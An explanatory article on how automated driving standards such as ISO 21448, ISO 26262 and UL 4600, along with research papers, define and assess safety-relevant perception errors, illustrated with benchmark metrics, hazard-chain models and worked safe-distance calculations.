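# How automated driving standards define safety-relevant perception errors

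## How automated cars perceive the road and which standards apply

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the entire driving task, within stated conditions and without continuous supervision by a human driver. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the car's surroundings, and software turns the recordings into a list of nearby road users. This list always contains some errors. Most harm nobody, but some, which researchers call safety-relevant perception errors, make the car brake or swerve needlessly or fail to make a necessary emergency manoeuvre.

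Makers and regulators need a way to separate safety-relevant perception errors from harmless ones and to decide how much risk may remain. The central document is ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It refers to "output insufficiencies" that contribute to "hazardous behaviour" and does not use the term "safety-relevant perception error". Research papers define such errors more precisely.

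### Sensing, planning and acting

Engineers usually divide automated driving into sensing, planning and acting. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, break the sensing part down further. Weather and poor reflections affect what reaches the sensors. The sensors produce raw data, and perception software, which typically uses machine learning, fuses the data into a "world model". The core of this model is a list of objects, one for each road user or other movable thing around the car. A planner uses this list to compute a path and a speed. Actuators then steer, brake or accelerate, and the cycle repeats.

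The planner uses only the list. If a pedestrian is missing from it, even an excellent planner will compute a path as though that piece of road were empty. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) describes the scene available to either the car or a human driver as an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth".

A detector processes the scene repeatedly, so it may miss a car in one frame and detect it in the next, and the planner can then correct the path before the error causes harm. Engineers therefore distinguish closed-loop tests, in which the planner runs and the car reacts, from open-loop tests, which only compare the detector's output with the true scene. Most published accuracy scores come from open-loop tests, in which engineers can use one recording to test any number of detectors.

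How good the list has to be depends on where the car drives. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as the roads, speeds, weather and traffic. ISO also counts the system's state, including its sensing capabilities, as part of the ODD. In one of ISO's examples of misuse, a driver switches on a motorway function in a town, and the car fails to detect and react to a stop sign. Narrowing the domain can make the same detector adequate. For example, a detection range of 60 m is too short on a motorway but ample in a 30 km/h zone.

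The ODD also helps define the levels of driving automation, a scale from 0 to 5 that ISO adopted from the engineering society SAE. At level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the system also monitors the road, and a user stays ready to take over. A level 4 system needs no such user inside its ODD, and a level 5 system has an unlimited ODD. From level 3 upwards, nobody is continuously watching the road to catch perception errors by the ego vehicle, the engineers' term for the vehicle whose system they are analysing.

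### What a detector outputs

Public benchmarks show most concretely what goes onto the list. One of the best known is nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), six cameras, a lidar and five radars recorded the scenes, and the labels mark the true objects twice a second. *nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, requires a detector to output a three-dimensional box for each object, with one of ten classes, a velocity and, for most classes, an attribute such as "parked" or "moving". Each box also carries a confidence score, and any of these outputs can be wrong.

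| Output | Example of an error | How nuScenes scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | A car appears 1 m nearer than it is | Distance between the two centres on the ground, in metres |
| Size | A lorry's box is 2 m too short | One minus the overlap of the two boxes, once aligned |
| Orientation | A car appears to face the wrong way | Difference in heading |
| Velocity | A cyclist appears slower than the true speed | Difference in velocity, in metres per second |
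| Attribute | A parked car appears as moving | Share of wrong attributes |
| Class | A pedestrian appears as a cyclist | One missed pedestrian and one false cyclist |
| Confidence | A real pedestrian gets a very low score | Through the ranking of boxes in average precision |

Hoss and colleagues call a wrong position or speed a state error and a wrong label a classification error. An existence error is a mistake about whether an object is there at all. It can be a false negative, where the detector misses a real object, or a false positive, where it reports an object that does not exist.

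Phantom objects and missed objects can both persist for a long time. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) describe a phantom object that one tracking system reported ahead of the ego vehicle for 19 seconds. They calculate that braking for it would have slowed the ego vehicle by about 26 km/h. In another recording, a detector missed a real car in the ego vehicle's lane for about 16 seconds.

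Developers set a cut-off for the confidence score and discard the boxes below it. Lowering the cut-off generally reduces missed pedestrians but increases phantom detections, and raising it does the opposite. With an imperfect detector, no cut-off eliminates both kinds of existence error.

Counting perception errors requires a rule for when a reported box and a true object match. On nuScenes, they match if they have the same class and their centres lie within a set distance on the ground, for example 2 m. Other benchmarks require a minimum overlap between the boxes. With a 2 m limit, a car that the detector places 1.9 m from its true position counts as detected, with a position error. If the detector places it 2.1 m away, the car counts as a false negative and the reported box as a false positive. Hoss and colleagues call the border between state and existence errors fuzzy for this reason.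 A false negative rate is therefore hard to interpret without its matching rule.

### Why accuracy scores do not measure safety

The ordinary scores are simple fractions at bottom. Recall is the share of true objects that the detector found, and precision is the share of reported objects that were real. Average precision summarises how the two trade off as the confidence cut-off moves, and its mean over all classes (mAP) is the usual headline figure. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) adds the quality of the matched boxes:

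NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

The sum covers the five average errors in position, size, orientation, velocity and attribute, so finding objects and describing them well each carry half the weight. The formula does not include the path of the ego vehicle.

Kaul and colleagues compare two cases. In one, a detector misses a car parked 50 m away in an adjacent lane. In the other, it misses a car 10 m directly ahead, on a collision course. Each miss counts as one undetected object in the recall calculation, but the parked car normally doesn't affect how the ego vehicle should drive, while the car ahead may already be too close. With the reaction time (0.3 s) and braking limit (10 m/s²) that Kaul and colleagues use, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs just under 14 m to stop, so braking alone can't prevent the crash if the car ahead is stationary.

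The nuScenes benchmark scores the detection of vehicles only up to 50 m away and pedestrians up to 40 m. At 130 km/h, the same arithmetic gives a stopping distance of 76 m, so a detector could miss a stationary lorry 60 m ahead and cause a crash without losing any points. These range limits are hardly a fault in a dataset from two cities, but they would be a serious problem in a safety argument that applied the score to motorways.

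Conventional scores often penalise errors of little consequence. On the nuScenes and Argoverse 2 datasets, Kaul and colleagues found that 65% to 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for criticality. These figures are rough, because they chose the thresholds themselves and offer the method for screening errors, not as a replacement for closed-loop tests. Hoss and colleagues report that the ranking of detectors on nuScenes would change significantly if the main score were based on how errors affect a planner instead of on mAP. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes its own safety score, found critical errors in the DeepAccident dataset that the conventional scores did not capture. A detector can therefore rise in the rankings while getting worse at the few cases in which somebody could be hurt.

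### Faults, and systems that are not good enough

Car makers already had a safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, when these problems arose. It deals with functional safety, meaning hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as when a memory chip fails or a programming mistake sends the wrong command to the brakes. The current edition dates from 2018. Its successor is a working draft, and the comment period on the vocabulary part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, closed in March 2026.

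ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that a function is safe as long as it works as intended. This assumption does not always hold for perception, which can cause unsafe behaviour even when no component has failed. In one ISO 21448 example, an automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a motorway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The camera may have produced a clear image and the processor may have run the software correctly, but the software was not accurate enough for that sign in those circumstances.

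ISO 21448 covers cases in which a system without faults is still not good enough. The specification may be incomplete, for example because its writers overlooked an uncommon road sign, or the system may perform inadequately, for example because a sensor's range is too short. The standard also includes a causal model of how these shortcomings lead to harm. The standard excludes cyberattacks, deliberate abuse and direct harm from the technology, such as eye damage from a lidar beam. It is also not intended for functions with well-established test methods, such as airbags.

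The boundary with ISO 26262 is less clear than this suggests. ISO acknowledges that the gaps could be considered systematic faults, but treats them separately because the remedies differ. Hoss and colleagues give a more fundamental reason for the separation. ISO 26262 implicitly requires a full specification of what the system should do, but nobody can write complete rules for what counts as a pedestrian, so developers supply examples in a training set instead. Without a full specification, tests of perception can never be complete.

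ISO 21448 is recent and still being revised. ISO first published it in January 2019, under the title *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, as a publicly available specification, which is more provisional than a full standard. ISO aimed that version mainly at emergency braking and at driver assistance of levels 1 and 2, and warned that higher levels might need additional measures. The first edition as an International Standard followed in June 2022. It extended the scope to all levels of driving automation and added a clause on what manufacturers must do once the cars are on the road. A second edition reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, but the 2022 edition remains current until ISO publishes the new one.

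### The neighbouring standards

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a publicly available specification that adapts and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the parts of a vehicle that use AI. ISO has begun to turn it into a series of full standards. On 7 October 2026, it registered projects for Part 1 of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, on definitions and concepts, and Part 2, on general requirements.

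ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of a whole driving system at automation levels 3 and 4. ISO published it in April 2025, replacing a technical report from 2020, and has already marked it for revision.

The American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories (2020) published the first edition of UL 4600. The standard requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The third edition, announced in UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), added driverless lorries to its scope. A meeting notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists an annex with an example safety case for the committee to discuss in April 2026.

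These standards describe which hazards to look for, what to analyse, what evidence to collect and how to argue from it, but they don't set a permitted rate of missed pedestrians. ISO 21448's example of a tolerable level of risk is one accident per "X km", with X left for the manufacturer to fill in, and its sample endurance test lasts "Y" hours. Underwriters Laboratories stated that UL 4600 contains no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable risk levels. However, according to Hoss and colleagues, who read the version put to the vote, UL 4600 requires manufacturers to support the claim that perception performs acceptably with at least the false negative and false positive rates.

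According to ISO/PAS 8800, the uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. A miss rate that is tolerable in a campus shuttle at walking pace could be disastrous on a motorway, so a single number would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. But without a common number, each maker has to work out and defend its own, and two makers following the same standard could arrive at quite different figures. In June 2026, ISO began a technical report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, which may narrow the choice of measures. The standards are also voluntary in themselves, unlike binding rules such as UN Regulation No. 157, which covers level 3 automated lane keeping systems.

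## How ISO 21448 links a perception error to harm

An object missing from the car's list leads to injury only if the planner acts on the incomplete list, the car then moves dangerously, somebody or something is close enough to hit, and nobody prevents the crash. ISO arranges these steps in a cause-and-effect model and names each one. Most of the definitions are in Clause 3 of ISO 21448, and the rest come from the ISO 26262 vocabulary.

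### From low sun to a crash

Suppose an automated car is driving west on a motorway shortly before sunset. It detects vehicles with a single forward camera, and a lorry has stopped in its lane, directly below the sun.

| Link | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | A gap in the specification, or a limit of technical capability, that contributes to hazardous behaviour | The detector misses low-contrast objects in glare |
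| Triggering condition | A "specific condition of a scenario" that starts the system's reaction | A lorry stands directly below the low sun |
| Output insufficiency | The wrong output of one element, once a triggering condition activates its insufficiency | The lorry is missing from the object list |
| Hazardous behaviour | No definition in either standard | The car keeps its speed instead of braking |
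| Hazard | "potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level" | A possible collision with a vehicle ahead |
| Hazardous event | "combination of a hazard and an operational situation" | The car fails to brake while closing on the lorry |
| Harm | "physical injury or damage to the health of persons" | The crash injures people in the car |

An element is a part of the system, such as a camera or a piece of detection software. The term "output insufficiency" applies to a single element, and "hazardous behaviour" to the whole car. A functional insufficiency can exist at either level. In one of ISO's examples, an incomplete specification of adaptive cruise control leaves the car too close to the vehicle in front. A better detector wouldn't help, because every sensor reading could already be correct.

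Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, count both the missed object and whatever makes it hard to detect as part of the triggering condition. They also sort a scenario's conditions by what they affect. The lorry's colour may affect the camera image but not what happens if the car fails to brake. Road friction affects the outcome but not the image, and the lorry's presence in the lane affects both.

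Real crashes have happened in similar conditions. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into collisions involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, in reduced visibility. It closed the preliminary stage in March 2026, according to NHTSA's *Closing Resume* (2026). The follow-up covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust degraded the cameras, according to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). To connect glare to a crash, investigators also have to establish what the detector reported, what the planner did with it and why the driver didn't intervene.

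### A missing definition

Hazardous behaviour links what happens in the car's electronics to what happens on the road, but neither standard defines it. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out that the obvious ways to define it are circular, because ISO defines a hazard as something that hazardous behaviour causes, and functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions as things that contribute to hazardous behaviour. They propose starting from harm instead, so that a hazard is any potential source of harm and hazardous behaviour is behaviour that can lead to a hazard.

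The gap matters mainly when engineers count hazardous behaviours, rather than when they discuss a single example. A company that counts every needless touch of the brakes as hazardous behaviour will report a much higher rate than one that counts only emergency stops. ISO lets manufacturers set physical parameters for when a behaviour becomes hazardous, so two manufacturers could use different thresholds.

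Putze and colleagues also work through an example in which the chain branches. An automated car follows a lorry with plates of ice on it, and its sensors can only partly observe the lorry's load. The car's failure to drop back is the hazardous behaviour, and the short distance is the hazard. A hazardous event occurs when the ice starts to fall. The falling ice also activates a different insufficiency, a poorly specified evasive manoeuvre, which could endanger a car in the next lane or make the automated car swerve dangerously. A full analysis has to add up all such routes to the same injury.

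In this example the hazard exists before any collision, whereas ISO's own examples treat the collision as the hazard. Putze and colleagues prefer to define the hazard as starting earlier because emergency braking, which still works until impact, then counts as a way of controlling it.

### Errors that stop inside the system

The car in the lorry example has only one camera, so the missed detection leads directly to hazardous behaviour. ISO calls a weakness like this a single-point functional insufficiency. If the car also has a radar, and its software accepts a detection from either sensor, the car still brakes when the camera misses the lorry but the radar detects it. The camera's weakness then contributes to harm only in combination with another weakness, such as radar software that filters out stationary objects. ISO calls this a multiple-point functional insufficiency. The same camera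 weakness can therefore be classified differently depending on the rest of the car's system.

Software that accepts detections from either sensor also accepts phantom objects from either, so adding the second sensor may make the car miss fewer lorries but brake needlessly more often. Dense fog degrades both cameras and lidar, so a single triggering condition could also activate both sensors' insufficiencies.

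Other perception errors do not change the planner's output. The planner may compute the same path whether or not the car detects the lorry if the lorry is parked on the hard shoulder, or if the car is already stopping behind another vehicle that it has detected.

The planner can also recover from a brief miss, but not from a persistent one. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore describe dangerous errors as patterns over time, such as the total time a detector misses an obstacle during the approach, whether in one stretch or several. Under Kaul and colleagues' braking assumptions, a car whose camera can detect the lorry from 50 m away can fail to detect it for about 2.6 seconds while travelling at a constant 50 km/h and still stop in time. At 130 km/h, with detection possible from 100 m, the limit is only about 0.7 seconds.

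Under ISO 21448, a weakness is a functional insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour. Until analysts have established that connection, the term is "potential functional insufficiency". Research papers are often less strict. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), for example, counts missed objects and ghost objects as output insufficiencies regardless of what the car did next.

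### The severity and controllability screen

Under Clause 6 of ISO 21448, analysts consider what the whole car might do wrong and what harm could follow, and they leave the causes to Clause 7. To identify possible wrong behaviours, Czarnecki and Kuwajima apply words such as "no", "more" and "less" to the intended behaviour, a technique known as a hazard and operability analysis. If the car is meant to brake behind a stationary vehicle, the possible wrong behaviours are not braking, braking too much and braking too little.

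The analysts then rate the possible consequences on two scales from ISO 26262. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive). Controllability measures how well the people involved can avoid the harm by reacting in time, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). The driver is the main person who can react in a level 2 car, but a driverless car leaves only passengers and other road users, and none of them could quickly move a broken-down lorry out of its way, for example. Putze and colleagues suggest also counting the driving system's own reactions.

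The screen checks only whether a hazard's severity or controllability is rated zero. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) summarise the rule in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*: analysts drop a hazardous behaviour only if each of its hazards is either controllable in general or harmless. Otherwise, the manufacturer must set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and look for the insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could cause the behaviour, in both known and unknown scenarios.

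Needless braking, for instance for a phantom object, is a good test of the rule. The first case is a car that brakes with another close behind. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated this for a remotely driven car that brakes to a standstill when it loses its radio link. They took about 186,000 starting positions from drone recordings of cars following each other on a straight urban road, and calculated how often the following car would hit the one in front.

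| Reaction time of the following driver | Collisions when the front car brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Collisions when it brakes half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

The ranges come from two models of how the following driver brakes. The percentages are shares of starting positions. They do not predict real crash rates, because many positions come from the same pair of cars and the simulation leaves out how often a car has a close follower. A phantom object may also vanish before the car has come to a standstill. The results are still enough for the screen, and needless braking stays in the analysis. C0 does not apply because the driver behind sees no reason for the braking and cannot reliably avoid a collision, and guidance that Brettin and colleagues cite assigns at least S1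 to rear impacts above roughly 4 to 10 km/h.

On an empty road, needless braking can't cause a rear-end collision, and if everyone in the car is wearing a seat belt, analysts could plausibly rate the consequences S0. They still can't drop needless braking, because the rule covers all the hazards of a behaviour, and the hazard when another car follows closely is enough to keep it. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO retains unintended braking because of rear-end collisions. ISO also lists falls by the occupants as a hazard, and these can happen with no car behind.

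Needless braking causes harm less often when the road is empty. Exposure is the share of time a car spends in a dangerous situation, such as having another vehicle close behind it. Clause 6 of ISO 21448 leaves exposure out of its screen, although ISO allows manufacturers to consider it when they plan their tests. Putze and colleagues regard the omission as a step backwards from ISO 26262, which rates exposure, and complain that ISO gives no general reason for it. However, the omission makes the screen more cautious, because a dangerous situation stays in the analysis no matter how rare it is. It also creates extra work on hazards that may turn out to be negligible.

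Their criticism of the zero ratings is harder to answer. C0 requires only that people can control the event "in general", which leaves room for occasional harm. S0 requires that no harm results, but a hazard is by definition something that can lead to harm, so no hazard could receive S0 if the requirement is read literally. They suggest changing S0 to "no harm in general".

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) covers a US investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas from the 2021 and 2022 model years. When the agency closed the case in June 2026, it listed 1,182 complaints made to it but no crashes or injuries. A manufacturer might cite this record as evidence that the braking is "controllable in general" (C0). An analyst could reply that complaints don't show how close the car behind was each time, and that a rear-end collision remains possible.

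### The inattentive driver

The driver of a level 2 car has to correct the system's mistakes, so a perception error usually injures someone only when combined with a second failure. ISO illustrates this with a motorway assistant that includes a camera for monitoring the driver. A triggering condition activates a weakness in the road sensing, and the car follows a wrong path. The driver isn't paying attention and doesn't correct it in time. A different triggering condition activates a weakness in the monitoring camera, so the system fails to detect the inattention and respond. Harm occurs only if all of these happen together and there is something for the car to hit.

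Inattention is a form of misuse, which ISO defines as usage "in a way not intended by the manufacturer or the service provider". Misuse is direct if it can contribute to the hazardous behaviour, such as using a motorway function in a town. It is indirect if it only makes the behaviour harder to control or an accident more severe. Falling asleep at the wheel is indirect misuse, because the car would have taken the same wrong path with an alert driver. Unbuckling a seat belt in a moving automated car is also indirect misuse.

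ISO 21448 covers misuse only if it is reasonably foreseeable, and sleeping at the wheel certainly is. *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a member of the US Congress called on the regulator in September 2026 to act against misuse of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving systems. In a 2021 draft, ISO cited a driver who uses a substitute hand to fool a hands-on-wheel sensor as an example of abuse outside the standard's scope.

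Harm is less likely because it requires several failures, but multiplying their probabilities as though they were independent would be risky. ISO notes that misuse can result from overconfidence in the system. A driver who has seen the assistant work perfectly for months may watch the road less, so better perception could lead to more inattention. The two triggering conditions can also be related. Low sun that dazzles the road camera may also prompt the driver to put on sunglasses, which could hide the driver's eyes from the monitoring camera.

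This example also shows that ISO's model is broader than the definition of a safety-relevant perception error. When a monitoring camera mistakes a sleeping driver for an alert one, the error matters because it removes a safeguard, even though it does not make the car brake or swerve and the camera plays no part in detecting the lorry ahead. ISO includes such errors in a second branch of the model, where an insufficiency leads to an "inability to prevent or detect and mitigate" foreseeable indirect misuse.

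### Components rated "quality management"

To decide which hazards need special attention, analysts using ISO 26262 combine severity, controllability, and exposure, which runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability). The result is either an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements, or the rating QM ("quality management"), which means that ordinary quality processes are enough. Components with no ASIL requirements are called QM components.

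Engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm argue that this rating has led to a persistent misunderstanding that QM components cannot create SOTIF hazards (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026, *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*). They consider this assumption especially dangerous for perception software that uses AI.

Under the rules of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, a hazard rated QM can still be relevant to SOTIF. The ASIL table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce has 36 combinations of severity, exposure and controllability, and 18 of them lead to QM. Clause 6 of ISO 21448 would keep all 18 for further analysis because their severity and controllability are above zero. One of them (S3, C2, E1) is a life-threatening hazard that drivers can normally control and that arises only in very rare situations.

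Abbaspour and colleagues describe the screen inconsistently. They write that a behaviour needs further investigation if its severity *or* controllability is above zero, but in their worked example they require both to be above zero. Betschinske and colleagues also require both in their summary of the rule. With "or", analysts would have to investigate even a behaviour that nobody can control but that harms nobody.

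Abbaspour and colleagues work through one case study, a level 2 function for hands-off driving on motorways. The function uses perception software to determine whether the car is on a suitable road. In their scenario, the car is on a similar road close to a motorway, and the system misidentifies the road as the motorway. The system offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

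In the ISO 26262 analysis, the unintended activation is rated S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM. The justification is that the driver is responsible for activating the function only where it is safe. The SOTIF analysis uses the same severity and controllability ratings, but they lead to an assessment of the residual risk. The argument about the driver's responsibility is also weak in the SOTIF case, because the car itself offered the function and the driver may not know that the road is unsuitable.

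Abbaspour and colleagues did not measure how often a real system makes this mistake, and they report no crash from it. They assume that the residual risk is too high and, as a proof of concept, derive requirements to reduce it. Among other things, the software must combine satellite positioning, camera and radar, and may misjudge the road at most once in ten hours. They give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of a risk target. At 100 km/h, one misjudgement in ten hours is one per 1,000 km, so the software would meet that target only if at most one misjudgement in a thousand led to an undesired event. They give no evidence for such a ratio.

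The case supports the claim that a QM component can contribute to a SOTIF hazard, since one plausible example is enough to show this. It provides no evidence of how common such hazards are or how many companies overlook them. It also does not justify the demand that every AI perception component, whatever its rating, undergo a full SOTIF assessment. Under Clause 6, analysts can already set aside behaviours that are harmless or controllable in general, so a component that can contribute only to those behaviours would not need a full assessment.

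## Which perception errors change the car's driving decision

Clause 6 of ISO 21448 deals with the behaviour of the whole car, but engineers who test a detector have only a list of its errors, often tens of thousands, and must work out which could lead to dangerous behaviour. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues at Intel and Mobileye (2022) define safety-relevant perception errors as exactly those that change the planner's decision about safety. Such an error causes the car to make an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or omit a necessary one.

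### Overstated and understated risk

A Type I error makes the situation look more dangerous than it is, as when a phantom object appears or a car ahead seems nearer or slower than it is. A Type II error makes the situation look less dangerous than it is, as when the detector misses a car or places it too far away. Type I errors can cause the automated car to make needless emergency manoeuvres, and Type II errors can cause it to omit necessary ones, but many errors of both types have neither effect. For example, a phantom in the next lane is not safety-relevant if the automated car drives exactly as it would have without it.

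Oboril and colleagues call a safety-relevant error severe if it can cause a collision rated S2 or S3 on the severity scale of ISO 26262. As a first estimate, they set the threshold at a speed difference of 30 km/h between the two vehicles on impact. A severe error causes harm only if the traffic situation is also dangerous, and the paper combines the two into an estimated crash rate. For a phantom object, the situation is dangerous when another car is following closely. At 130 km/h, a phantom that makes the car brake at 8 m/s² for one second can cause a severe collision only if the car behind is less than 20 m away.

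Researchers disagree about how seriously to take Type I errors. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) treats phantom objects as a matter of comfort and argues that an object that appears too near is typically harmless, because the car drives more cautiously. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) similarly treats overestimating the distance to a truck as more dangerous than underestimating it. That ranking makes sense if only the vehicle ahead is considered. In the simulations by Brettin and colleagues, however, needless braking often ended in a rear-end collision when the following driver reacted slowly, so the 2022 definition is right to include both types of error.

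### A distance test for the car ahead

To apply the definition, engineers need to know when the planner would start an emergency manoeuvre. Oboril and colleagues assume a planner that follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Under RSS, a car has to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to avoid hitting it "no matter what". Once the gap is too short, the car must carry out a "proper response", as *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the rules, explains. For a vehicle straight ahead, this normally means braking. The planner's decision therefore changes at one particular distance, and a Type II error about the vehicle ahead is safety-relevant when:

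perceived distance > required safe distance > real distance

If the detector misses the vehicle altogether, the perceived distance counts as infinite. For Type I errors, the inequality runs the other way.

The safe distance follows from a worst case. The rear car is travelling at speed v_r when the front car, travelling at v_f, brakes as hard as it can, at b_f. During the reaction time ρ, the rear car may still be accelerating at a, so it covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches the speed v_r + a·ρ. It then brakes at b_r, the least braking it can count on, and needs a further (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) to stop. Meanwhile the front car travels v_f²/(2·b_f) before it stops. The gap must cover the difference, which gives the formula in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020):

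safe distance = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)

For example, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s (72 km/h). It accelerates at 2 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.5 s, then brakes at 6 m/s². It covers 10 m + 0.25 m while reacting and 36.75 m while braking from 21 m/s. The formula's last term is zero because the vehicle ahead is not moving, so the safe distance is 47 m.

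If a stationary vehicle is 40 m away and the detector places it at 60 m, the error is safety-relevant because the planner should brake but won't. The same 20 m error makes no difference if the vehicle is 60 m away and the detector places it at 80 m, since both distances are above 47 m. An error of only 1.5 m is safety-relevant if a vehicle at 46 m appears at 47.5 m, although nuScenes, with a matching limit of 2 m, would record the vehicle as detected. Buerkle and colleagues concluded that no universal threshold for critical position or speed errors is possible because the limit depends on the situation, but they still used errors of about 1 m and 3 m/s as benchmarks.

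The error in the distance to the farther vehicle is irrelevant at 60 m, but it becomes severe if it persists as the car approaches. If the detector keeps overestimating the distance by 20 m, the planner starts braking when the vehicle appears to be 47 m away but is actually 27 m away. At a steady 20 m/s, the car travels 10 m while reacting. Braking at 6 m/s² over the remaining 17 m slows it only to 14 m/s, so it hits the vehicle at about 50 km/h.

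The inequality also misses some errors that the definition covers. Suppose the detector places the stationary vehicle correctly at 40 m but reports it driving away at 20 m/s. If the planner assumes vehicles ahead brake at no more than 8 m/s², the last term of the formula is 25 m and the safe distance shrinks to 22 m. The planner doesn't brake, so the error is safety-relevant by definition. The inequality misses it because the perceived and real distances are equal. Engineers can catch such errors by calculating the safe distance twice, once with the perceived speeds and once with the real ones.

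### A different planner, a different list of errors

Suppose a software update raises the planner's assumed braking from 6 to 8 m/s². The safe distance falls to 38 m, and placing the vehicle at 60 m instead of 40 m is no longer a safety-relevant error. If an update for wet roads lowers the assumed braking to 4 m/s², the safe distance rises to 65 m, and the error at 60 m becomes safety-relevant. A manufacturer that has sorted its perception errors by this definition has to sort them again whenever the planner changes, even if the detector stays the same.

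This dependence on the planner is inconvenient but realistic, because the same missed object can be harmless with one planner and fatal with another. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this dependence while the car is driving. Its method inserts a hypothetical object at one location after another and checks whether the planner's action would change, which produces a map of the places where an unseen object would matter. For a braking controller, the map is a corridor in front of the car that changes with speed and path, and it is empty when the car is already braking as hard as it can. The method then runs a high-resolution detector only on those places and on the detections that the current action depends on.

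On three driving datasets, this method used about a quarter of the pixels and led to the same driving action as a high-resolution scan of the whole image in about 98% of frames. Test engineers could use the same kind of probing after an update to find the errors they need to recheck. However, the map has gaps because the probing only tests hypothetical objects with a fixed size and closing speed, placed on a finite grid.

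Pham and colleagues also show why examining objects one at a time can be misleading. Some planners add up the effects of several objects, so missing either of two objects may not change the car's action even though missing both does. In other scenes, two objects each justify hard braking, so missing one changes nothing, but missing both may be disastrous. The definition refers to "a perception error" in the singular and does not specify how to treat such combinations.

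Errors can combine over time in the same way. For example, tracking software might pass an object to the planner only after five detections in a row, while the detector misses a stationary car in every second frame. The car never brakes, yet correcting any single miss would not change the decision, because it would produce only three detections in a row. The distance test has a different weakness, because it counts each missed frame separately. Oboril and colleagues point out that in a recording of 1,000 frames, one miss lasting 500 frames gives the same error rate of 0.5 as 100 misses of five frames each, but they leave the duration of errors to future work. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose patterns over time that address this problem.

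The most serious objection is that the planner itself may be wrong. On ice, where the car may brake at only 2 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of about 120 m. A planner that still assumes 6 m/s² would not brake for a stationary vehicle 80 m away, whether or not the detector found it. Missing the vehicle would then count as harmless, and correcting the planner would make the detector look worse. Oboril and colleagues set planning errors aside because a safety framework such as RSS can guard against them, but RSS can do this only if its parameters suit the road. One solution is to judge the perception error by what a car should do, not by what this planner would have done.

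### Relevance from physics and traffic rules

Mori, Storms and Peters (2023), in *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories*, determine which objects are relevant without using a planner. They treat an object as relevant if it could limit the ego vehicle's safe actions, given the physical limits of both vehicles and the traffic rules. They assume the worst case for both the other vehicle's behavior and the road's curvature, since neither is known.

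They apply the idea to motorways and distinguish situations by whether each vehicle is moving towards or away from the other, with a separate case for merging. They pair each situation with a behavioural requirement from German traffic law. When the ego vehicle is following another, it must be able to stop if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. When another vehicle is following the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle must not impede it needlessly, so vehicles behind can be relevant too.

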